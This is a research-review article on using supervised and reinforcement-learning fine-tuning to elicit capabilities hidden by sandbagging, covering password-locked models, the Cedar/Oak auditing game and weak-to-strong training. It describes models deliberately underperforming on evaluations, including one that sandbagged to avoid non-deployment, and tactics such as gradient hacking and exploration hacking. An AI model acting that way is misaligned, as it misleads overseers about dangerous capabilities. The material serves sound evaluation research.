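# Supervised and Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning as Ways to Elicit a Model's Capabilities

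## Fine-tuning as a test of what a model can do

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it already can. Evaluators usually measure what a large language model can do by giving it prompts and grading its answers. Developers and government institutes run such tests for skills that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the scores inform decisions about release. If a score understates what the model can do, a company may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

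An evaluator who doubts a model's low score can fine-tune the model, or train it further on the task, and then test it again. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model gives to demonstrations, which are worked answers to the task. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes SFT as the most widely adopted method for eliciting a concealed ability. SFT and RL can produce quite different scores for the same model, in which case the evaluator has to determine which score to trust.

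### Why a prompted score is only a lower bound

Luck aside, a model that solves 40% of a set of problems under one prompt can solve at least 40% of them, and a better prompt might raise the score. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about harmful behaviour. Testers cannot try every input, since there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst that the model could produce.

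Testing a model only with prompts can greatly underestimate what it can do. Researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are forms of further training meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice biology test correctly. After an unlearning method called representation rerouting, it answered 26% correctly, about what it would get by guessing among four options. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best attack that altered the model's weights or internal activations raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning was especially effective across the experiments.

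A model's score under prompting can be too low for mundane reasons. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A more worrying reason is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, for example in a test of dangerous capabilities. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

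To keep these cases apart, Greenblatt and colleagues offer informal definitions, since they know of no rigorous ones. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes any prompt that itself supplies the ability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knew no French could use it to pass. A capability is hidden from someone when a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person does not know the prompt, so it can be hidden from an outside auditor even if the developer knows about it.

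On these definitions, one successful prompt proves that a model possesses a capability, but no number of failed prompts proves that it lacks one. The definitions deliberately exclude a skill that no reasonable prompt brings out but a little fine-tuning would create, even though anyone who can download the weights could have it within a day. As a test of what a model possesses, fine-tuning can therefore miss an ability that is there or teach one that was not. The fine-tuning attacks in the biology experiment used biology papers, so the 66% may reflect knowledge the model gained during the attacks. Che and colleagues also report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning, which makes teaching from scratch an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one.

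### What each method needs

SFT needs demonstrations. Write *x* for a problem and *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of a demonstration. SFT adjusts the model's weights so as to minimise the negative log-probability of those tokens:

loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each term in the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token of the demonstration, given the problem and the tokens before it. If a demonstration has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33. The model never has to produce the good answer itself for this to work. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the loss, so training pushes the model strongly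 toward that token, even though the model would almost never have written it.

RL needs a way to score attempts. It adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected reward:

*J* = average of *R*(*x*, *y*) over answers *y* that the model itself samples for problem *x*

In the main experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, the reward *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so *J* is the model's expected accuracy. Because *J* is an average over the model's own samples, RL depends on exploration, the range of behaviour that the model samples during training.

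An advantage of RL is that scoring a model's output is often much easier than demonstrating the task. For example, a tester who could not write a given program can still run the model's version against test cases. When no available expert can do a task, a score may be the only training signal the evaluator has.

### When a fine-tuning test deserves trust

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Evan Hubinger (2023) explains what an evaluator must assume to trust the result of each kind of test. The tests are meant to show whether a model could do a task if it tried, even when the model might deliberately fail.

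With prompting alone, no training follows a wrong answer to change the model, so a model that recognises the test can answer in whatever way suits it. The evaluator has to assume that the model is not gaming the evaluation, and needs a reason to believe this other than the evaluation itself. In Hubinger's view, disguising the test does not remove the need for this assumption, because some things are easier to check than to produce. He borrows an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose prime factors evaluators cannot supply. A cautious model could treat every situation as a test until someone shows it the factors, which it can verify with one multiplication.

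In the version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that Hubinger considered, the evaluator collects questions with known answers, splits them at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. The training and test questions therefore come from the same distribution. The model has no influence over which answers it trains on, and training pushes against deliberate failure. The evaluator still has to assume that the model isn't gradient hacking, which means arranging its own thinking so that training doesn't change it in the intended way. For instance, a model might commit in advance to failing badly whenever it notices that its goals have shifted, so that any update that shifts them increases the loss. Hubinger thought gradient hacking would be very difficult, since the model would have to predict how changes to its own weights would alter its thinking. He expected SFT tests to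 remain trustworthy until models were well past human ability, except in unusual setups, such as one where a model can edit its own weights.

Hubinger placed RL between prompting and SFT as a test of what a model can do. RL still counteracts deliberate failure, but only if the model sometimes succeeds during training and the evaluator can reward that success. Hubinger gives the example of testing whether a model can rent cloud servers and train other models on them. If the model can do this but never does it during training, there is no success to reinforce, and the model appears incapable. This is called exploration hacking, where a model strategically alters what it tries during RL to influence the outcome of training. Hubinger accepted this weakness because RL can be used for tasks that people can grade but cannot demonstrate.

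His case for SFT has held up fairly well on gradient hacking and less well elsewhere. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports it with evidence from tamper resistance, the attempt to build models that stay safe under further training. One such method, TAR, optimises the weights directly for resistance to fine-tuning, with full control over the data and the optimiser, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning still undo it. A model trying to resist fine-tuning from the inside would have fewer means and should therefore find it harder. The argument covers only SFT on a model of roughly human ability, and better tamper-resistance methods would weaken it.

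*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published in January 2025 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that SFT can also fail for more ordinary reasons than gradient hacking. A model may do best with strategies that no human would use, so training it to imitate human demonstrations holds it back. There may also be too few demonstrations. A random split also gives less protection than it seems to when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, and one of the test tasks is secret collusion with another model. If the model sandbags only on collusion, the training never addresses that behaviour, and the low score on that task is not evidence about whether the model can collude. These objections matter more to an evaluator today than gradient hacking does. They concern what is in the data, which someone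 has to check case by case.

Hubinger supported his ranking with an argument but no experiment. Testing it was hard because it required a model with a hidden ability whose true size the experimenter knew. Fabien Roger, then at Redwood, proposed building one in *Password-locked models* (2023). A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a weaker model otherwise. Roger wrote that he would be surprised if SFT on high-quality answers did not remove the lock extremely quickly. He did not predict the same for RL, because a model that gives only poor answers would keep giving them unless it could reach good answers through gradual improvements.

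Roger tested RL on very small Pythia models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In one task, the model added single-digit numbers and wrote out its steps. The data used to lock the models always gave correct answers for easy sums, which had two to six numbers. For hard sums, which had seven to ten, it trained the model to leave out the seventh number and all after it unless the password was present. Roger then fine-tuned the models on the easy sums and ran RL on both easy and hard sums, without the password. Accuracy on the hard sums barely rose in any of four runs. The two smaller models evidently still had the ability, since the password brought it out after RL. The two larger models had lost much of it by then.

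In Roger's other task, the models had to write product reviews that a classifier would rate as highly as possible. RL succeeded immediately, and the models often collapsed into stock phrases such as "excellent product". That success is weak evidence about locks, because a model with no lock, trained only on reviews of three stars or fewer, learned the same trick. Roger also put little weight on the failure at addition, because he thought more training and more skill with RL might overcome it. He did not test his prediction about SFT.

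### Building a model with a known hidden ability

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* describes two established ways to make a model sandbag on demand. Researchers can prompt an ordinary model to underperform, or they can train the underperformance into its weights, which is called password-locking. Another prompt might override a prompted instruction, so a trained lock poses the harder problem. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locking.

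They begin with a strong policy (in this literature, a policy is any rule or model that turns a problem into an answer). For code, the policy is a capable base model that they fine-tune further on the task to make the ability they will then hide as strong as possible.

The next step is to create a weak policy by fine-tuning a much smaller model on the strong policy's answers. Without this fine-tuning, the small model often makes no real attempt at the task. This choice also reflects the realistic assumption that an evaluator can usually get at least poor demonstrations.

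The lock itself is ordinary SFT, on a training set that mixes two kinds of example:

problem → answer from the weak policy

password + problem + password → answer from the strong policy

The problems in both halves come from the same distribution, so only the password indicates which policy the model should imitate. The default password is the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In the weak half, four out of five prompts contain a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game, and the rest contain none. The model therefore cannot simply learn to do well whenever a prompt contains an odd sentence. Training starts from the strong policy's base model, which ensures that the locked model is large enough to have the ability.

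In the last step, the experimenters grade the finished model on problems it has not seen, with and without the password. If it scores high with the password and low without it, the model has the ability but does not show it unless given the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made this check a formal rule for their own locked models, which they built from a model with 70 billion parameters. The password had to raise the score on at least one task by at least 10 percentage points, with statistical significance on 100 samples, and it could not contain any hint about how to solve the task. A hint could raise the score by giving the model an ability it lacked. If the password did not restore the score, the low result might mean only that the training had destroyed the ability.

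Greenblatt and colleagues did this for four main tasks. The coding task uses problems from two public collections, limited to those that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could solve. MATH is a set of competition-style mathematics problems that call for written reasoning. In the critique task, the model reads a faulty program and explains what is wrong. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects.

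| Task | Problems | Base model that receives the lock | Weak model | Source of the strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Base model after SFT on GPT-4 solutions |
| MATH | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Base model as it stands |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Base model after SFT and then training on preferences between its own critiques |
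| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The exam's answer key |

"7B" and "1B" mean 7 billion and 1 billion parameters. These models were small even in 2024 and predate models that reason at length before answering, so any number from them should be reported with its date.

The team divided each set of problems into four parts: 10% to train the weak policy, 40% to train the lock, 30% for the later attempts to remove it, and 20% for the final grading. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore cannot come from memorised test answers. The score is the proportion of problems the model gets right when it always picks its most probable next token. A code answer is right if the program's output matches the reference output. The standard for critiques is looser, requiring only that a separate language model rate the critique as close enough to a reference explanation. The team set that threshold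 by labelling 50 critiques by hand, and they call the method imperfect.

### The recovered share

With the lock in place, the experimenter sets the password aside, fine-tunes the model as an evaluator would who had never heard of it, and grades it again. That gives three scores. The locked level is the model's score without the password before any elicitation, the password level is its score with the password, and the third is the score after elicitation. The recovered share puts them together:

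recovered share = (score after elicitation − locked level) ÷ (password level − locked level)

A hypothetical model has a locked level of 10% and a password level of 50%, and reaches 42% after fine-tuning. It has gained 32 of a possible 40 points, so the recovered share is 80%, even though a score of 42% would look mediocre on its own. On another task, with a locked level of 40% and a password level of 60%, the same 42% would be a recovered share of 10%.

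Greenblatt and colleagues plot plain scores beside the two reference levels, so readers must calculate for themselves what share of the gap between those levels a method recovers. Later work often reports that share directly. For example, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tests a method that edits a model's activations and reports that it recovers 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven locked models.

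A share above 100% can result from noise or, in the case of fine-tuning, from training that taught the model something beyond what the password unlocks. The share is unreliable when the gap between the two levels is small. If the gap is 4 points, an error of 2 points in the final score changes the share by 50 percentage points. Calculating the share also requires a password level, which an evaluator with an ordinary model does not have. Such an evaluator has only the scores from before and after training, and must use experiments on locked models to judge how much capability the training may have failed to elicit.

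## Eliciting with good demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the demonstration supplies the answer, so training works even on answers that the model would almost never give. To choose each token, a language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. At each step of a demonstration, SFT pushes the correct token's score upward with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model currently gives that token. The push is 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and 0.999999, close to the maximum of 1, when *p* is one in a million. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning (RL), the average push is only *p*(1 − *p*), because the model must sample the token before it can be rewarded. For the one-in-a-million token, RL's average push is therefore about a million times weaker than SFT's.

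Lowering the loss only guarantees progress on the demonstrations themselves, though. A model could learn to recite one worked solution and still answer every other problem badly, but the evaluator needs the training to carry over to new problems. This is at least plausible in a password-locked model, because the model has already learned both a good way and a bad way of answering. A general shift from the bad way to the good one would lower the loss on every demonstration at once. Only experiments can show whether training produces that shift and how many demonstrations it needs.

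### How many demonstrations a locked model needs

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tried SFT on their four locked models. For demonstrations, they used GPT-4's solutions for code and MATH, reference explanations for the code critiques, and the answer key for MMLU. They avoided answers from the strong policy that the password unlocks because a real evaluator would not know which style of good answer a model could most easily follow. They trained all of each model's weights on the same few demonstrations, passing a single demonstration through the model between 256 and 1,024 times.

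On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Code and MATH scores came close to the password level, but critique scores stayed well below it, probably because the model could not imitate the reference critiques well. The MMLU score also approached the password level, but only after a few hundred demonstrations.

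These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each number of demonstrations, the team chose the training length that gave the best average test score over three runs. An evaluator would need some graded problems to make the same choice, and might do worse on a first attempt.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needs so many more examples because a one-letter answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. Suppose, in an invented example, that the good way of answering makes each token of a 200-token solution 5% more probable than the bad way does. The whole solution is then 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times more probable under the good way. Now suppose that on a four-option question the good way gives the right letter a probability of 0.6 and the bad way gives it 0.25, the same as guessing. The letter is only 2.4 times more probable under the good way,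 so it is weak evidence about which way the model should adopt.

A model can also easily fit a single-letter answer without improving in general. If the only demonstration's answer is C, the model can lower its loss by favoring C on every question. Answer length may not explain the whole difference, because the arithmetic above simplifies how gradient descent works and the MMLU runs also used a tenth of the learning rate. Still, evaluators who can choose should prefer demonstrations that include the working.

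Further training, regardless of what the demonstrations contain, accounts for only a small part of the recovery. When the team trained the locked models on more answers from the weak policy, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

The result also holds when the lock is not a literal password. In one variation, the model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. A few correct solutions in the Spanish format were enough for it to solve other problems in that format, although it had seen no such solutions while the researchers were building the lock.

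These results call for caution, partly because the researchers had usually trained the strong policy for the task, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that SFT may need many more demonstrations when good answers are less salient to the model. They consider their results a better guide to deliberate sandbagging than to abilities that testers have failed to prompt for.

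### Locks that are harder to remove

The locks may have been easy to remove because the researchers had added them with SFT. Earlier research found that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which more fine-tuning can easily undo. A real model might learn to underperform much earlier in training, and that behavior might be much harder to remove.

Training a large language model from scratch was too expensive, so the team tested this with small transformers of 18 million parameters on a toy task. The prompt named a sequence of functions and gave four digits, and the model had to apply the functions in order, writing the result of each. For example, given functions 3 and 5 and the digits 1 6 1 8, it would have to write 0 9 0 7, the result of function 3, and then 0 0 7 9, the result of applying function 5 to 0 9 0 7. The weak policy computed 16 of the 32 functions correctly and copied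 the digits unchanged for the other 16.

Some of the models learned both policies from the start of training, with a one-token password to indicate which to follow. Others first learned to compute all the functions correctly, and the researchers then locked them with SFT. The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. Among the models locked with SFT, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. But every model eventually unlocked, and the number of demonstrations was small overall.

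A factor of two to four hardly matters if one demonstration is normally enough, but it matters more for a task like MMLU, where it could raise the number needed from a few hundred to a thousand. The same factor also might not hold for a language model thousands of times larger.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made language models' hidden abilities harder to elicit by using circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning could still elicit the hidden abilities in those experiments, but steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs without training it, failed on the circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning the models to stop refusing harmful requests also raised their scores in some cases.

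SFT had more mixed results in later work on the same kinds of model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* compares several methods on Mistral models with each type of lock. Two of the methods involve no training. One puts five worked examples in the prompt, and the other, prefilling, writes the start of the model's response.

| Accuracy after elicitation | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
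|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Prefilling | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| SFT on all weights | 28% ± 17 | 18% ± 4 | 58% ± 2 | 29% ± 11 |

"Base" and "instruct" are the versions of Mistral before and after training to follow instructions. The SFT figures are averages over five runs, and the number after the ± sign is the spread between runs.

On the password-locked models, both prompting methods beat SFT by a wide margin. This is consistent with the 2024 experiments, in which a few single-letter answers recovered little. The team used only a small number of demonstrations from a pool of 400 MMLU questions, and these have single-letter answers, the least informative kind. On the circuit-broken base model, SFT recovered about twice as much as five examples in the prompt did. No method in the table was best against every lock, so an evaluator with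 only a few short demonstrations should also try prompting.

Results can also vary between training runs. The same team tested models that it had merely instructed to underperform. SFT on all the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, raised its average MMLU score from 27% to 64%, but the scores had a spread of 19 points across five runs. An evaluator who fine-tunes only once could get a bad run and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability, so repeating the training a few times is worth the extra compute.

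### The auditing game

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published a test of whether people who did not know could find out. The work came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The test was a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tasks. The blue team had to judge which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, and a referee enforced the rules.

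| Model | Built from | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Sandbags broadly by imitating a much smaller model |
| Oak | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Sandbags only on hacking challenges that use tools |
| Baobab | Devstral-Small-2505 | Benign, but overuses double negatives and repeats answer options |
| Maple | Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | Benign, but sometimes switches language while reasoning |
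| Yew | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Benign, but padded with 300 layers that do nothing, so that it looks like a much larger model |

The red team gave the benign models their odd features to attract false suspicion, and gave Oak the same verbal habits as Baobab. For comparison, the blue team also had an honest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model that Cedar imitated.

The tasks covered general reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), code completion (BigCodeBench), difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and hacking (Intercode CTF). In the hacking challenges, a model had to run commands on a computer to find hidden text.

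In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and declared Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, the only model fit to deploy.

The second phase allowed another 80 person-hours and some training. For each task, the blue team could use up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. This limit represented an evaluator who can obtain only a few human-written examples. But the blue team trained on one demonstration at a time, expecting this to unlock a sandbagger while teaching an honest model little. They chose a problem the model struggled with, trained it on Claude's solution for many passes, and kept the version with the largest gain.

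This exposed Cedar's sandbagging. Its scores rose most on the tasks where it had been sandbagging most, and each time the trained model scored above its password level. The blue team also became less suspicious of Maple. But the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges, the only tasks where Oak sandbagged. Only two of the team's five final classifications were correct, and it now classified Oak as benign after correctly flagging it in the first phase.

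After the game, the researchers gave Oak one demonstration, which raised its score on the hacking challenges by 35 percentage points, from 28% to about 63%. One correct demonstration of the task was therefore enough to elicit both sandbaggers' capabilities, though the researchers showed this for only one of them during the game.

Oak's result is also odd because the password raised its score by only 13 points, to 41%, while training raised it by 35, so the recovered share was about 270%. The original Llama model scored 56%, so Oak did worse than the original even with the password, but better after training. Much of Oak's failure came from badly formatted commands. For example, it often wrote "function" where the format called for "name", so the command never ran. One correct transcript shows the right format, which would help any model that makes this mistake, whatever the cause. The 35-point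 gain therefore probably came partly from removing the lock, partly from repairing damage, and partly from learning something new.

Demonstrations also improved the scores of honest models. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the blue team still believed that it was sandbagging on those questions. The trusted comparison model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning task. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

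These gains made it hard to tell sandbagging from ordinary underperformance. That matters much less to an evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can do, because they want the higher score whatever held the model back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can show that there was any.

The evidence for that advice is still limited. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model, and the red team trained them directly to underperform. A model that works out for itself when to underperform might better resist training.

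### When training on one task unlocks another

Evaluators often have demonstrations for harmless tasks but not for the dangerous ones they care about. Training on the harmless tasks would be enough if it also stopped the model from sandbagging on the dangerous ones. The 2024 experiments suggest that it might, but the auditing game gives some reason to doubt it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on the others. They split MATH by topic and by difficulty, and MMLU into science and technology, biology, law and business, and everything else. They also locked one model on both code and MATH. Training on one domain usually raised scores on the others about as much as training on a mixture of all of them. The transfer was complete on MATH and varied by subject on MMLU.

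They then gave each domain its own password. The model had learned to answer badly whenever it saw a password for the wrong domain, so the biology password would not unlock law. Training on even a few demonstrations from one domain still unlocked the others about as well as before. However, these locks were weaker than single-password locks. The models did better without the password and worse with it, especially when the domains were difficulty levels in mathematics, which are hard to tell apart.

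In the auditing game, training Cedar on one task also improved its performance on others. Training on one demonstration of a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41 points, to 100%. Training Oak on the general reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but did not raise its score on the hacking challenges. The blue team had run this kind of test during the game, and seeing no gain was one reason they cleared Oak.

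What seems to matter is whether the model was underperforming on the task that supplied the demonstrations:

| Experiment | Underperforms on the training task? | Underperforms on the other tasks tested? | Does training carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, one password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, one password per domain | Yes | Yes | Yes, about as strongly |
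| Taylor and colleagues, Cedar | Yes, to varying degrees | Yes, to varying degrees | Yes, except from tic-tac-toe |
| Taylor and colleagues, Oak | No | Yes, on the hacking challenges | No |

Giving each subject its own password in the 2024 experiment makes less difference than it seems to, because an evaluator's prompt contains no password, and without one the model had learned to imitate the weak policy in every subject. Good algebra solutions contradict that rule. If training on them weakens the rule itself, scores rise in geometry too, whatever its password. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly suggest that correct answers in general may be more salient to the model than correct answers in one subject, such as biology.

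Oak had learned a different rule. The red team trained it on about 21,000 examples of failure at tool-using tasks and about 1,000 correct answers to ordinary questions, so its training had already combined good answers to ordinary questions with failure at hacking. Another good answer to an ordinary question is consistent with that combination, so training on it should do little to change how the model behaves with tools. Oak did gain 7 points on general reasoning, but this probably repaired accidental damage from the red team's training, because its score there had been 8 points below the original model's whether or not Oak was unlocked.

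In another 2024 experiment, researchers left one category of problems out of the data used to build the lock, then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from that category. This was no more efficient than starting with an ordinary locked model. But the lock had spread to the missing category, so the model was answering badly there too. The experiment therefore did not test Oak's situation, in which the model performed well on ordinary questions.

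Two of Cedar's results complicate the explanation. On code completion, Cedar scored only slightly lower without its password (44%) than with it (48%), yet training on that task strongly improved its performance on others. This is possibly because the red team had trained Cedar to match the smaller model's probabilities for every next token, so a good demonstration could contradict that imitation even where it barely lowered accuracy. On tic-tac-toe, Cedar was underperforming by 37 points, but training on it brought no significant gains elsewhere. The model could have memorised a winning sequence of moves without changing anything more general.

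Oak's sandbagging may also have persisted because hacking with tools is so unlike answering questions. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because training on science questions did improve Cedar's hacking, and both models came from the same Llama model. The two models' locks differed in other ways, including how the red team trained them, and Oak is only one model. The 2024 models were also about a tenth the size of Oak and Cedar.

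A clearer test, which neither group ran, would use a model that sandbags on two tasks and performs normally on the rest. If the explanation is right, training on one sandbagged task should improve performance on the other, but training on the normal tasks should not help with either.

For now, an evaluator should not rely on training on harmless tasks to remove sandbagging on dangerous ones. Oak behaved like the model in Redwood Research's collusion example, which sandbagged only on a task its training left out. The evaluator needs at least one good demonstration of the dangerous task.

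## When demonstrations are weak, ill-matched or missing

Good demonstrations of a dangerous task can be hard to get. The available experts may be worse at the task than the model is, or they may write correct answers in a way the model cannot easily reproduce. For some tasks, nobody can write an answer. A model trained with SFT on poor demonstrations still gets a score, and an evaluator can easily mistake the limits of the demonstrations for the limits of the model.

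### Learning from a weaker model

Greenblatt and colleagues trained their password-locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2023. Llama-7B does better on these tasks than the weak policy the locked models imitate without the password, and worse than the strong policy they imitate with it. After training, the locked models scored higher than Llama-7B but below their own scores with the password, often far below. Adding demonstrations did not close the gap.

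More demonstrations don't help because SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as the demonstrator does, mistakes included. Extra examples therefore pull the model toward Llama-7B's level rather than its own best. The models probably ended above Llama-7B because they imitated it imperfectly. A capable model can predict correct answers from the problem, but Llama-7B's mistakes depend on its quirks, which are harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

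How much a model gains from weak demonstrations also depends on whether the mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose a demonstrator answers 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly. If it picks the right letter with probability 0.7 on every question, a model that copies it perfectly also gives the right letter the highest probability, so it scores 100% when graded on its most probable answer. But if the demonstrator always fails the same 30% of questions because of a misunderstanding, a perfect copy fails them too and scores 70%.

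In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had already studied strong models that learn from weak ones. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new problems, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. To set a ceiling, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model's score and this ceiling the large model closed when trained on the small model's labels.

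This measure resembles the recovered share but starts from the supervisor's score instead of the locked level, so the two are not comparable. For example, a locked model might rise from 10% to 35% when its password level is 50% and its demonstrator, the supervisor in this case, scores 30%. The recovered share is then about 63%, but the OpenAI measure gives 25%.

The large models beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the model it taught. For predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, it was usually about 10%.

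Burns and colleagues also found that larger models agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller models did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. They still copied some errors, and when the supervisor was much weaker, they copied more as training went on. In those cases, accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the model had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The team had more success adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions, even ones that contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did not work in every setting.

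These models were not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and on many of the language tasks the largest ones did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning. Eliciting a sandbagging model's capabilities could be much harder.

Later theory supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and concludes that the weak model must generalise well and be calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The strong model should also not train for too long, or it will fit the weak model's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree.

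In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and hacking skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that if Claude 3 had been hiding a greater ability, this training might have brought out only part of it.

### Two small effects

There is little evidence that mediocre demonstrations teach a sandbagging model to stop underperforming in general. Training on answers better than the ones it chooses to give might have this effect, and its score would then rise well above the level of the demonstrations before falling as it learned to imitate them. Greenblatt and colleagues looked for this overshoot by tracking scores during training on mediocre demonstrations. They compared the peak score with the score at convergence, which can itself be above the demonstrator's. The peak was higher only on MATH with Llama-7B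 as the demonstrator, and only slightly. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* calls the effect small and inconsistent, if it exists at all.

Burns and colleagues saw a larger rise and fall, but only when the supervisor was far weaker than the model it taught. Llama-7B is much closer in ability to the 7-billion-parameter models in the locking experiments, which may be why those models overshot so little.

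The same test included a harder kind of locked model, with one password for the strong policy and another for the mediocre one. These models could already answer at the demonstrator's level, and they matched it faster and more closely, exceeding it by even less. A sandbagging model that can accurately imitate a mediocre expert could therefore satisfy the training without revealing much more ability.

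The other effect was a slight rise in some scores after training on more of the weak policy's answers, which could mislead an evaluator into thinking that weak demonstrations had worked. The locked models had already learned to give such answers, so their scores should not have changed. Oddly, training on a few weak answers could raise the score more than training on many. The effect was strongest when the team trained for four times as many passes as it used with good demonstrations.

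The cause is unclear. In the toy task with small transformers, the effect appeared in models locked with SFT but not in those locked from scratch, though the team calls this result preliminary. This would fit with SFT creating a superficial lock that almost any further training disturbs. The effect matters most when weak demonstrations raise a score by only a few points, because the gain may have nothing to do with what the demonstrations contain. An evaluator can check this by training a second copy on the model's own ordinary answers and seeing whether its score rises as much.

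### Correct answers in the wrong manner

A demonstration can be correct and still fall short, as the reference critiques did on the code critique task. The team judged critiques by their closeness to the reference, so these were perfect demonstrations. Yet training the model on the strong policy's critiques instead brought its score very close to the password level. On code and MATH, switching to the strong policy's answers made no meaningful difference.

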